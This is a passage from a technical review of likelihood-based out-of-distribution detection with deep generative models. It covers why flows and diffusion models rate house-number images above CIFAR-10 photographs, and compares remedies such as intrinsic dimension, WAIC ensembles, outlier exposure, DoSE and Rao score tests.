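Ordinary nonlinear changes to pixel values alter the relative densities of images. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and we store their square roots, much as image formats store brightness on a curved scale. The square root stretches space by a factor of 2.5 around 0.04 and shrinks it to 0.625 around 0.64. This lowers the log-density of a very dark image by two bits per dimension relative to a bright one, nearly twice the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow.

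Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, measured the effect of a common conversion, from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value. For twenty CIFAR-10 photographs that weren't hand-picked, the conversion added between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. That spread of 1.58 exceeds the gap of 1.075 between the two datasets. However, they included no house numbers among the twenty images, so this doesn't show whether the conversion would correct the ranking of house numbers, worsen it or mostly add scatter.

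Kasieczka and colleagues, physicists who look for collisions that known particles can't explain, first tested whole detectors on a toy problem in two dimensions. Background events came from a Gaussian centred at 0 in each coordinate, and the signal came from one centred at 1. A normalizing flow and an autoencoder both detected the signal reasonably well. Both failed after the physicists replaced each coordinate with its cumulative probability. When the physicists instead replaced each coordinate $x$ with $\tanh(x + 2)$, both detectors ranked the signal as less anomalous than the background.

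A third detector, which estimated a likelihood ratio, performed equally well in every coordinate system. But its training sample was 10% signal events, an advantage that a detector of unknown anomalies wouldn't have. Kasieczka and colleagues call the toy problem contrived. On simulated collider data, the choice of coordinates had a smaller but not negligible effect.

A small change in pixel values is usually a small visible change, which is a reason to use pixels. But this is a fact about images and human vision, and nobody can infer it from the density. Le Lan and Dinh accept the use of such knowledge but want researchers to state it. They doubt that raw pixels are a good choice, because camera makers tune their sensors for particular uses and datasets such as CIFAR-10 shrink the original pictures arbitrarily.

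They illustrate the doubt with a mostly black picture. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The black pixels are spread over a range of shades, so their density is only as high as that of the white ones. A density threshold therefore flags only the dark grey pixels, which isn't obviously wrong, since dark grey is the rarest of the three. A person would point to the white pixels because they look so different from the black ones, but density at a point doesn't measure that difference.

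A better representation might therefore make likelihood a useful anomaly score. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that properties of image space make likelihood a bad score, and that it isn't inherently flawed. They report that it performs on par with the best current methods when computed on features from pretrained encoders, which agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' results on EfficientNet features. But Le Lan and Dinh's argument implies that even good features have many invertible rewritings, only some of which give a useful ranking.

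The argument applies directly only to densities, because an invertible relabelling doesn't change the probability of a discrete outcome. PixelCNN, which assigns exact probabilities, still gives higher ones to images of house numbers than to photographs, and a change of coordinates can't alter that ranking. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction doesn't carry over directly, but they note that someone still has to choose the categories. A camera that recorded dark shades in finer steps than bright ones would divide the same scenes into different outcomes with different probabilities.

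Likelihood ratios avoid the problem in theory, because the stretching factor multiplies both densities and cancels. In practice, the reference model can reintroduce the problem. Dauncey and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues' background model, which learns from images with some pixel values replaced by uniformly random ones. Values that are uniform on one brightness scale aren't uniform on another. The constant reference implicit in Bishop's rule has the same weakness.

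Dauncey and colleagues propose a score based on the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. The stretching factor doesn't depend on the parameters, so it disappears from the gradient, and gradient-based training therefore follows the same path in every coordinate system. They suggest that this may also explain why maximum-likelihood training produces good generators even though the likelihood is a poor anomaly detector.

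### Anomalies that share a score

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, similarly conclude that assumptions are needed, but their argument doesn't rely on changing coordinates. They prove that for any detector that reduces an input to one score, there is a foreign distribution on which it does no better than chance, even if the detector uses the exact familiar distribution. The proof requires only that different inputs can share a score.

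The proof works by moving probability among inputs with equal scores. For example, suppose the familiar data come from a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at zero, whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. Moving every point onto the diagonal line through the centre, without changing its distance, turns the round cloud into a line but leaves the distribution of log-densities under the Gaussian unchanged. The likelihood therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 at separating the two datasets, and so does the typicality score, which is computed from the likelihood.

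Zhang and colleagues show that no detector is guaranteed to work against every possible out-of-distribution source. Each detector has its own undetectable distributions, but these may look nothing like the anomalies that occur in practice, so a detector can still work very well on, for example, images of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should specify which sources they want to detect. Le Lan and Dinh cite the result as agreeing with theirs.

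### Overlap or error

The two papers disagree about house numbers. Zhang and colleagues blame the models. They argue that a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would assign zero density to house numbers, because one wouldn't expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples. Likelihood would then separate the two datasets perfectly, and a change of coordinates couldn't alter this, since a density of zero stays zero whatever factor multiplies it.

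This conflicts with the typical-set explanation, in which images of house numbers have a high density under the true distribution but are almost never sampled because they occupy so little volume. Zhang and colleagues object that the two distributions would then have to overlap, and that no method can separate overlapping distributions without error. The objection seems weak, because the error could be negligible. The centre of a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian overlaps with its shell in this sense, but a detector that measures distance from the centre would almost never confuse them.

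Their objection to the typical set itself is stronger. In the earlier example of 16 tosses of a coin that lands heads three times in four, the sequences with exactly 12 heads have a total probability of 22.5%. Replacing any one of them with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher probability, 23.5%, so a preference for small sets with high probability can't justify excluding the all-heads sequence. The members of a typical set do have nearly equal probabilities, but Zhang and colleagues see no reason why anomaly detection should need that.

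If estimation error is the cause, the error must barely change the test likelihood. Zhang and colleagues show with a small calculation that this is possible. In their example, the familiar distribution is uniform over a million images, and the foreign one is uniform over 10,000 others. A model that wrongly gives 1% of its probability to the foreign images assigns each of them $0.01/10^4 = 10^{-6}$ and each familiar image $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$. Every foreign image then has a higher likelihood than every familiar one, although the familiar log-likelihood has dropped by only 0.01 nats. With 100 foreign images, a drop of 0.0001 nats is enough to produce the same ordering.

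The calculation depends on the foreign images being few. Zhang and colleagues think this is plausible for real datasets, because far more combinations of pixels make a textured picture than a smooth one. For MNIST, Dauncey and colleagues find that all of the digits lie within a set of low-variation images that fills only $10^{-116}$ of the space of possible images.

Maximum-likelihood training also makes such errors likely, because it penalizes a model infinitely for giving zero density where data occur but only slightly for giving some density where they don't. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) describes an experiment on artificial data with a known density. Almost all true samples fell in the learned models' typical sets, but only about 40% of the models' samples fell in the true distribution's typical set, compared with about 95% expected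 from an exact model. This confirms that learned densities can spread well beyond the data, though it was a toy problem and the misplaced probability was much larger than the amount needed in the calculation above.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether PixelCNN++ can rank the two datasets correctly. They trained it to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST and lower that of MNIST, and compared this with ordinary training, using five runs of each. The AUROC on MNIST rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the log-likelihood of FashionMNIST test images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562, or about 0.02 bits per dimension. PixelCNN++ can therefore assign low density to digits and still fit clothes well. This method doesn't produce a detector for unknown anomalies, because the training used MNIST digits.

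On this view, the success of the typicality test isn't evidence that typicality is the right definition of an anomaly. If a model wrongly assigns too much density to out-of-distribution images, their likelihoods will be far from the in-distribution average, and a two-sided test will flag them whatever their true density is.

Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise gives every possible image some density, so they assume the true density is positive everywhere. An exactly zero density does look like an idealisation, but Zhang and colleagues don't really need it. If the true density of house numbers were ten bits per dimension below that of photographs, converting the colours would probably leave the ranking intact, and only a much more extreme change of coordinates could reverse it. Nobody can measure the true gap, and Zhang and colleagues admit that their assumption is untestable.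 Still, it is hard to believe that house numbers have higher density than photographs in the distribution that produced CIFAR-10.

A perfect model would therefore probably pass the standard benchmark, but this conclusion doesn't extend to anomalies within the familiar distribution. Le Lan and Dinh write that nobody knows in general whether anomalies lie outside that distribution, and that it isn't unusual to assume they can occur within it. Kasieczka and colleagues face this case because a new particle may produce events in the middle of the range of ordinary ones.

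### When a better fit detects worse

When the distributions overlap, a wrong model can detect out-of-distribution data better than the true density. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating a trained Glow as the true distribution and drawing 40,000 images from it. A smaller Glow, trained briefly on those images, fit new samples worse than the true density, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it detected CelebA faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. They present this as an awkward consequence of assuming that the distributions overlap.

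Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, draw a different lesson from the same effect. Most of their criticism concerns classifiers, but they extend it to generative models. A detector needs the likelihood ratio, which the density of the familiar data doesn't determine on its own, so estimating that density better needn't improve detection.

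In their example, familiar data come from a Gaussian centred at 0 and foreign data from one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. The model is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation and an adjustable centre $\mu$. It fits perfectly at $\mu = 0$, but detection approaches its best as $\mu$ goes to minus infinity and the fit becomes infinitely bad. The perfect model flags values in both tails, although the foreign data lie mostly to the right. A model centred far to the left flags only large values. The AUROCs follow from the Gaussian formulas, and the last column adds a case in which the foreign data lie to the left.

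| Model centre $\mu$ | Foreign data centred at 2 | Foreign data centred at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect fit) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −3 | 0.921 | 0.081 |

The worse-fitting models detect anomalies slightly better than the better-fitting ones if the out-of-distribution data lie to the right, but much worse if the data lie to the left, so someone who doesn't know where the anomalies will be has no reason to prefer a bad fit.

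Li and colleagues found the same tension in real data. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, with one component per class, to a ResNet-50 classifier's features of ImageNet photographs. The out-of-distribution images came from ImageNet-OOD, whose classes were absent from the classifier's training data. As they gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, the likelihood of in-distribution images fell and detection steadily improved. They also trained RealNVP models of different sizes on CelebA and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 images. The models with the worst likelihoods detected them poorly, but past a certain point, models with better likelihoods had lower AUROCs.

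They also tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, using its training loss as an approximate bound on the likelihood. It detected iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately, although it had never trained on them. The experiments show that a model with better likelihood on familiar images isn't reliably a better detector. They can't show what a perfect model would do, because none of the models tested is perfect.

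A last example from Li and colleagues involves neither coordinates nor estimation error. Suppose a collection of pet photographs contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, and a model gives the exact frequency of every breed. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a typical dog breed has a probability of 1 in 2,000 and a typical cat breed 1 in 20. A typical dog therefore looks 100 times more anomalous than a typical cat when judged by likelihood. A model that only distinguished dogs from cats would rate them equally, which is better for detecting other animals, but detecting rare breeds requires the detailed model.

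## How can a model rate images highly and never generate them?

Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers higher likelihoods than photographs, yet its samples never look like house numbers. Both can be true because likelihood is a density. How often a model generates a kind of image depends on the total probability of the region those images occupy, which is roughly density times volume.

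### A dense region that nobody samples

As the Gaussian shell example showed, the region around a single peak can have high density but very little probability. The same can be true of a separate region far from the training data. Suppose a model with 3,072 dimensions draws nearly all its samples from a standard Gaussian, which stands for photographs. With probability $10^{-100}$, it draws from a second, distant Gaussian, which has half the standard deviation in every direction and stands for house numbers.

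Halving the spread in 3,072 directions divides the volume that the samples fill by $2^{3072}$, or about $10^{925}$, and multiplies their density by the same factor. The small weight takes back only a little of this:

$$\frac{p(\text{typical house number})}{p(\text{typical photograph})} \approx 10^{-100} \cdot 2^{3072} \approx 10^{825}$$

The house numbers are about $10^{825}$ times denser than the photographs, but only one sample in $10^{100}$ is a house number. A computer that had generated a billion images per second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than $10^{27}$, far too few to expect a house number. In bits per dimension, the smaller spread raises the log-likelihood of house numbers relative to photographs by exactly 1, and the small weight lowers it by 0.11. The resulting gap of 0.89 is not far from the 1.075 that Nalisnick and colleagues measured with Glow.

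Training would not remove the second Gaussian, because deleting it would raise the log-likelihood of a photograph by only about $10^{-100}$ nats.

The reverse error can't happen on this scale, so a model trained on house numbers can't overrate photographs in the same way. Suppose the training data come from the narrow Gaussian and the foreign data from the wide one. To give both the same density, the model would have to assign the foreign data about $10^{925}$ times as much probability as the training data, but its total probability is 1.

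### Counting directions

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) propose in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that simple images occupy little volume because they vary in fewer directions. The local intrinsic dimension of a point is the number of directions in which the data can vary around it. A point on a circle drawn on paper has two coordinates but a local intrinsic dimension of 1, because it can only move along the circle.

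One can also define the dimension by how fast the amount of data grows with distance from a point, as *SupLID* (2025) does for image segmentation. Doubling the radius of a small ball doubles the data inside it if the data lie on a line, and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. In general, the probability within a small radius $R$ grows roughly as $R$ to the power of the intrinsic dimension.

Kamkari and colleagues illustrate the link to volume with two Gaussians in three dimensions. One is a thin sheet, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller $\varepsilon$ in the third. The other is a thread, with $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in two. They define the volume around each peak as its probability divided by its density, which gives

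$$\text{volume} \propto \varepsilon^3 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}}$$

where LID is the local intrinsic dimension, 2 for the sheet and 1 for the thread. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the thread has a thousandth of the sheet's volume. If 1% of samples come from the thread, its peak is still about ten times denser than the sheet's. An image can lose many more directions than one. If each lost direction shrinks the volume tenfold, 100 of them shrink it by $10^{100}$.

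The geometry explains how a model can give images high density but negligible probability, but not why this happens with images of house numbers in particular. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on earlier findings that flows learn mostly local features, which house numbers share with photographs.

### Estimating the dimension from a model

Many estimators of intrinsic dimension rely on a point's neighbours in the data. They can't estimate the model's dimension around an image of a house number, because the model never generates images near it. Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate the dimension from the trained network itself.

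For a flow, they run the network from noise to image and compute its Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the noise alter the image. The singular values of this matrix measure how much the flow stretches the noise in different directions. The estimated dimension is the number of singular values above a threshold $\tau$. Without the threshold, the estimate would always be 3,072, because an invertible map never flattens a direction completely.

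A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Its network estimates the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest. For a slightly noisy image, this direction points back toward the surface on which the data lie, at right angles to it. Kamkari and colleagues make more noisy copies of an image than it has dimensions and collect the estimated directions for these copies in a matrix. The number of singular values above $\tau$ estimates how many directions lead away from the surface, and subtracting this number from 3,072 gives the intrinsic dimension.

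No single value of $\tau$ worked well on every dataset, so they chose the value at which the average estimate for 80 training images matched that of local principal component analysis, which counts the directions in which an image's nearest neighbours vary. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the final detector had an AUROC of 0.936 on SVHN with $\tau$ calibrated this way, compared with 0.730 and 0.737 at two fixed values.

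On artificial data with 800 coordinates and known intrinsic dimensions from 50 to 200, the estimates settled at the correct value over a range of thresholds. For photographs, the correct value is unknown, and the diffusion estimates differ greatly from those of established methods. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that their detector works anyway because it needs the estimates only to rank the images.

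### Two thresholds

The detector accepts an image only if its likelihood and intrinsic dimension are both high. Like Bishop's rule, it rejects images with low likelihood, but it also rejects images with high likelihood and few directions of variation.

Kamkari and colleagues tested it on every pairing of datasets within two groups. The greyscale group was MNIST, FashionMNIST, Omniglot and EMNIST, which extends MNIST to handwritten letters. The colour group was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, CelebA and Tiny ImageNet. They used a flow with more flexible coupling layers than Glow's, because Glow's samples had visible artefacts. The table gives AUROCs for some of the pairings.

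| Training data, foreign data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| FashionMNIST, EMNIST | 0.394 | 0.596 | 0.339 | 0.568 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
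| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 0.485 | 0.491 | 0.452 | 0.458 |

The second threshold removes the reversal on SVHN and MNIST. Unlike subtracting the compressed file size, it doesn't worsen detection on the pair where likelihood already works. Faces and handwritten letters remain hard to detect, and detection is close to chance on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

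These figures are more favourable than a user could expect. A detector with two thresholds has many possible settings for each rate of false alarms. Kamkari and colleagues tried up to 500,000 pairs of thresholds and kept those that caught the most foreign images, which a user who doesn't have those images can't do. Measured this way, a combination should always do about as well as the better of its two parts, and on some pairs of datasets it did no better. Intrinsic dimension alone had an AUROC of 0.936 on SVHN and 0.014 on the reverse pairing, while likelihood alone had 0.063 and 0.987. The combination had 0.936 and 0.987.

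It's also unclear how much the dimension adds to the likelihood. Rejecting images whose likelihood is too high would give the CIFAR-10 flow an AUROC of $1 - 0.063 = 0.937$ on SVHN. For models trained on CelebA, the same rule would give the flow 0.854, below the detector's 0.949, but would give the diffusion model 0.913, above the detector's 0.747. Kamkari and colleagues tried replacing the dimension with the size of the log-likelihood's gradient, which did much worse, but this doesn't test an upper limit on the likelihood. Their scatter plots are better evidence for the dimension, because digits and clothes overlap on each score alone but separate clearly when likelihood is plotted against dimension.

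### Generated images with low likelihoods

Kamkari and colleagues also scored images that the models had generated. A flow trained on MNIST distinguishes real digits from FashionMNIST's clothes by likelihood with an AUROC of 1.000. When they replaced the real digits with digits generated by the flow, the AUROC fell to 0.007, which means the flow almost always gives photographs of clothes higher likelihoods than its own digits. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the same change lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 0.063 to 0.014.

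They use this result against Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, who attributed the original reversal to errors in the estimated densities. A model's density is exactly right for its own samples, so when out-of-distribution images get higher likelihoods than those samples, it shows that a reversal can occur without estimation error.

But it doesn't show that the models fit their training data well. Under a perfect model, real and generated digits would have the same distribution of likelihoods, but here the generated digits have far lower likelihoods. This gap may also explain why the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues usually worked worse when they estimated the entropy from generated images.

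### What the densest images look like

Ordinary sampling almost never reaches the densest regions, so researchers have to search for them. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) does this for diffusion models. Its method starts from pure noise and removes it randomly, as usual, until a chosen noise level. It then follows a deterministic path that would lead to the most probable image if the data were Gaussian. For real images, the path may not end at the true maximum. But on CIFAR-10, at every noise level tested, the resulting image had a higher density than all 512 images that ordinary sampling produced from the same starting point.

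The images were blank when the random phase stopped at a high noise level, looked like cartoons at a moderate level, and were blurry at a low level. The training data contained no cartoons. For a model of face photographs, ordinary samples averaged 1.01 bits per dimension, and the densest group averaged −4.01. The figure can be negative because a density can exceed 1. Each image has 196,608 values, so the difference is almost a million bits per image.

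Blurring real face photographs also raised their likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how small the compressed file was. The set had 192 images at each of seven blur levels, up to very strong, and this wide range probably inflates the correlation. Karczewski and colleagues attribute the higher likelihoods to lower intrinsic dimension, since a blurry or cartoon-like picture has less local detail that could vary.

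Their own follow-up, *Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025), weakens that explanation. In a model that generates larger ImageNet images, negative log-density had a correlation of up to 84% with compressed file size, while a newer estimate of intrinsic dimension from Kamkari's group reached only 29%. Density therefore seems to track detail much more closely than the estimated dimension does. The estimate may be inaccurate, or the number of directions may matter less than how far images vary along them.

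The follow-up also shows how to control density during generation. Shrinking the starting noise toward the Gaussian's centre removes detail from the picture but keeps its subject. Karczewski and colleagues derived a condition under which this also raises the picture's density, and the condition held for 97% of the starting points they tested with a CIFAR-10 model. Very low densities give broken images.

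### Geometry and entropy

The entropy identity gives the same answer for the mixture in 3,072 dimensions. The second Gaussian has 3,072 bits less entropy than the first. Its KL divergence to the model is 332 bits, the negative base-2 logarithm of its $10^{-100}$ weight in the mixture. Subtracting the divergence from the entropy gap leaves 2,740 bits, again a factor of about $10^{825}$ in likelihood. Entropy corresponds to the logarithm of a region's volume, and the KL divergence measures how little probability the region receives.

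The same reasoning roughly explains why the CIFAR-10 Glow never generates house numbers. The KL divergence from SVHN to the model is at least 1,020 bits. If the model distributed its probability among house numbers in the same proportions as SVHN does, it would generate one at most once in $2^{1020}$, or about $10^{307}$, samples. The true rate could be higher, because part of the divergence may come from a difference in those proportions.

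So the geometric account mostly restates the entropy account for a single image. This helps with detection, because a model's intrinsic dimension can be estimated at one input, whereas entropy describes a whole dataset. But intrinsic dimension captures only part of the volume. In the mixture, both Gaussians vary in all 3,072 directions, so they have the same intrinsic dimension even though their volumes differ by a factor of $10^{925}$.

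Kamkari and colleagues see a larger difference, objecting that the entropy account assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. They find it very plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. But the identity requires only that the model give SVHN images some density, as every flow with Gaussian noise does, even if the two datasets don't overlap. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, who proposed the entropy account, also co-wrote the geometric paper, which describes the two accounts as somewhat aligned. Kim and Yoon likewise treat intrinsic dimension and compressed file size as measures of an image's complexity.

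Bomatter and colleagues start from the same distinction between density and probability but don't estimate dimension. A flow preserves probability, so a region of images that it almost never generates corresponds to a region of noise that it almost never draws. They therefore test whether the noise corresponding to an image looks like a typical Gaussian sample. Noise from such a region is rare, but a particular test may not detect this.

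## Do ensembles, training on outliers or combined statistics repair detection?

If a model's high likelihood for house numbers were an accident of training, other models trained on the same photographs might not share it. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glows had changed almost nothing in 2018, but an average hides how much the five disagree. Choi and colleagues built their detector on that disagreement. They train several models from different random starting points and score each image with the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC), a quantity that statisticians use to estimate how well a model will predict new data:

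$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

The mean and variance are taken across the models. A low value marks the image as out-of-distribution, either because its likelihood is low or because the models give it widely differing likelihoods.

WAIC computed from five Glows trained on CIFAR-10 detected SVHN with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.075 for a single Glow. On CelebA, the AUROC rose from 0.756 to 0.997. With VAEs trained on FashionMNIST, it rose from 0.423 to 0.766 on MNIST. Detection of upside-down photographs remained near chance, at 0.504.

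Choi and colleagues also trained several GANs and measured how much the outputs of their discriminators, the networks that classify images as real or generated, differed. Compared with a single discriminator, this raised the AUROC from 0.451 to 0.871 on MNIST but lowered it from 0.683 to 0.623 on SVHN.

### Why WAIC was not expected to work

The result on SVHN puzzled Choi and colleagues themselves. They had fitted ten Gaussians to overlapping samples from one standard Gaussian, and WAIC was highest at the centre and fell steadily with distance. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the fitted Gaussians differ only in their centres, which vary around zero with standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate. Then

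$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \text{constant} - \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + s^2\right)\|x\|^2$$

The $\tfrac{1}{2}$ comes from the mean log-likelihood and the $s^2$ from the variance. The models agree most at the centre, so the variance penalty favours that almost empty region even more than the likelihood does. If house numbers score highly for the same reason as the centre of a Gaussian, WAIC should accept them too. Choi and colleagues themselves reported "the intriguing observation that WAIC shouldn't work".

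### Failed replications

Other groups could not repeat the result. When Nalisnick and colleagues computed WAIC with five of their own Glow models, the scores for house numbers overlapped with or exceeded those for CIFAR-10 photographs. They found that the two differences they knew of from the original experiment, the optimisation algorithm and the use of early stopping, did not matter. Using PixelCNN++, Ren and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.221 for WAIC on FashionMNIST against MNIST.

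A third test is harder to dismiss because Alexander Alemi, who co-wrote the WAIC paper, also co-wrote *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In that paper, Warren Morningstar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.143 for WAIC on SVHN with five Glows, compared with 0.064 for the likelihood. WAIC also worsened detection where the likelihood already worked, lowering the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.990 to 0.802 for Glows trained on SVHN.

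Careful groups may get opposite results because the penalty is the variance between models, which grows with the square of their disagreement. In the 2018 experiments, Glow's log-likelihood was about 2,290 nats higher for house numbers than for photographs. To cancel this gap, the variance must be about 2,290 larger for house numbers. If the models agree closely on photographs, a standard deviation of 48 nats on house numbers, or only 0.022 bits per dimension, is enough. Half that standard deviation would cover a quarter of the gap and leave the reversal in place, while doubling it would make the penalty four times the gap, and detection could be nearly perfect.

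WAIC's success on SVHN may therefore depend on small differences in how the models were trained. Choi and colleagues similarly suggested that the likelihoods of house numbers could be very sensitive to a model's starting point and settings. The units also matter, because if someone applied the formula to bits per dimension instead of nats, the models would have to disagree by about one bit per dimension to cancel the same gap. It is unknown whether either effect explains the failed replications, but a detector this sensitive isn't a dependable repair.

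### Showing the model some outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues changed the model instead of the score. Their method, outlier exposure, gives a PixelCNN++ extra training on CIFAR-10 images and auxiliary pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. A margin loss compares a familiar image with an outlier:

$$\max\left(0,\; m - \left[\log p(x_{\text{in}}) - \log p(x_{\text{out}})\right]\right)$$

The loss is zero once the familiar image's log-likelihood exceeds the outlier's by at least the margin $m$. Suppose $m$ is 3,000 nats and the log-likelihoods are −7,000 for the familiar image and −6,000 for the outlier. The loss is then 4,000, and training raises the familiar image's log-likelihood relative to the outlier's until it is 3,000 nats higher. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this removed the reversal on SVHN, although detection there stayed well short of perfect.

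The method relies on the auxiliary images helping the model detect anomalies it hasn't seen. This can fail if the outliers are too narrow. When Kirichenko and colleagues used only faces as outliers, their flow still didn't reject house numbers. Morningstar and colleagues argue more generally that a model trained on particular outliers becomes too closely tuned to them and may be confidently wrong about others. Choi and colleagues call the need to specify anomalies in advance a severe flaw when anomalies are rare, as with medical seizures, or when an adversary chooses them.

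Their experiment on credit card fraud shows how much training on examples of anomalies can help. A classifier trained on both normal and fraudulent transactions had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.946 for a VAE trained only on normal transactions and 0.947 for an ensemble of VAEs scored with WAIC. When set to catch 95% of the frauds, the classifier wrongly flagged 4.0% of normal transactions, the single VAE 15.7% and the ensemble 15.2%. But the test frauds came from the same source as the training frauds, which gives the classifier an advantage it would lose against new methods of fraud.

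The typicality test by Nalisnick and colleagues treats a batch as in-distribution unless the evidence shows otherwise. They argue that a safety-critical system should treat it as out-of-distribution by default, and suggest that auxiliary data could also help to build such a test.

### Several statistics from one model

Two images can have the same log-likelihood even if the terms that sum to it differ. Suppose Glow's latent and volume terms are typically −4,000 and −3,000 nats for a face. An out-of-distribution photograph with terms of −4,500 and −2,500 has the same total of −7,000, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can detect it, but both terms may be far outside their ranges for faces.

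Morningstar and colleagues exploit this with a density of states estimator (DoSE), named after the count in physics of how many states of a system have a given energy. It works as follows:

1. Train a generative model and compute several statistics for every training image. For Glow, these are the log-likelihood, the latent term and the volume term.
2. Estimate how common each value of each statistic is among the training images, using a smoothed histogram called a kernel density estimate.
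3. For a new image, compute the same statistics and add up the logarithms of their estimated densities.
4. Flag the image if the sum is low, with a threshold set on held-out familiar images.

Adding the logarithms assumes that the statistics are independent, but Glow's can't be, because one is the sum of the other two. A second version of DoSE avoids this assumption by using a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training images' statistics taken together.

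Morningstar and colleagues also derive a bound that helps to explain why good likelihood training doesn't produce a good detector for single images. If $p$ is the true distribution of familiar data with entropy $H$, and $q$ is the density used for detection, then

$$P\left(\left|-\log q(x) - H\right| > \epsilon\right) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_p[\log q(x)]}{\epsilon^2}$$

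The left side of the bound is the chance that a familiar image looks atypical. Maximum-likelihood training reduces only the KL divergence and does not constrain the variance, which is large for photographs. The group hoped to use the bound to choose the best statistic, but several statistics gave indistinguishable values, so the group combined them.

For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the first version of DoSE had an AUROC of 0.973 on SVHN, compared with 0.870 for the typicality score on the same models. The results for a Glow trained on CelebA's faces are more informative, because Nalisnick and colleagues had called the overlap with CIFAR photographs a fundamental limitation. On CIFAR-10, the typicality score for this Glow had an AUROC of 0.634, while the two versions of DoSE had 0.861 and 0.949. The limitation therefore applies to the total likelihood, not to every statistic computed from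 the model.

It's less clear that DoSE recognises content. With the same face model, the first version separated ordinary photographs of faces from their mirror images with an AUROC of 0.945. A mirrored face is still an ordinary face, so the detector must be responding to some small regularity that a person would probably consider irrelevant.

### Gradients of the likelihood

DoSE's statistics for Glow depend on splitting the model's log-likelihood into a latent term and a volume term. Almost any generative model, however, provides a gradient, which measures how an image's log-likelihood would change if each parameter changed slightly. At the end of training, the gradients of familiar images roughly cancel out, because otherwise further training would improve the fit. An unfamiliar image may have a large gradient in a new direction.

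The statistician C. R. Rao turned this idea into a test in 1948. If $g$ is the gradient for an image, Rao's score statistic is

$$S(x) = g^\top F^{-1} g, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\left[g g^\top\right]$$

The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, records how large the gradients usually are and how they vary together. With a single parameter whose gradient has a variance of 4, an image with a gradient of 6 would score $36/4 = 9$. For a large network, the full matrix is too large to use. Dauncey and colleagues calculate that the matrix for their Glow model, which has about 44 million parameters, would take up about 7,700 terabytes.

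Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, combine the score statistic with typicality. They keep only the diagonal of the matrix, which they estimate from the training images. Their Gaussian example shows that the two statistics can fail in different cases. The gradient is zero at the centre of the Gaussian, so the score statistic misses a point there, but typicality rejects it. Typicality misses two foreign points that lie at the usual distance from the centre but have only positive coordinates. These points lie in similar directions, so in 3,072 dimensions the squared length of their sum is about 10,055 instead of the expected 6,144, and the score statistic detects them.

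To combine the tests, Bergamin and colleagues compare each statistic with its values on held-out familiar images. This gives a p-value, the share of familiar images with a more extreme value. Fisher's method then merges the two p-values into

$$X^2 = -2(\ln p_1 + \ln p_2)$$

which follows a known distribution, the chi-squared with four degrees of freedom, if the image is familiar and the tests are independent. For p-values of 0.04 and 0.10, $X^2$ is 11.0 and the combined p-value is 0.026, stronger evidence than either alone.

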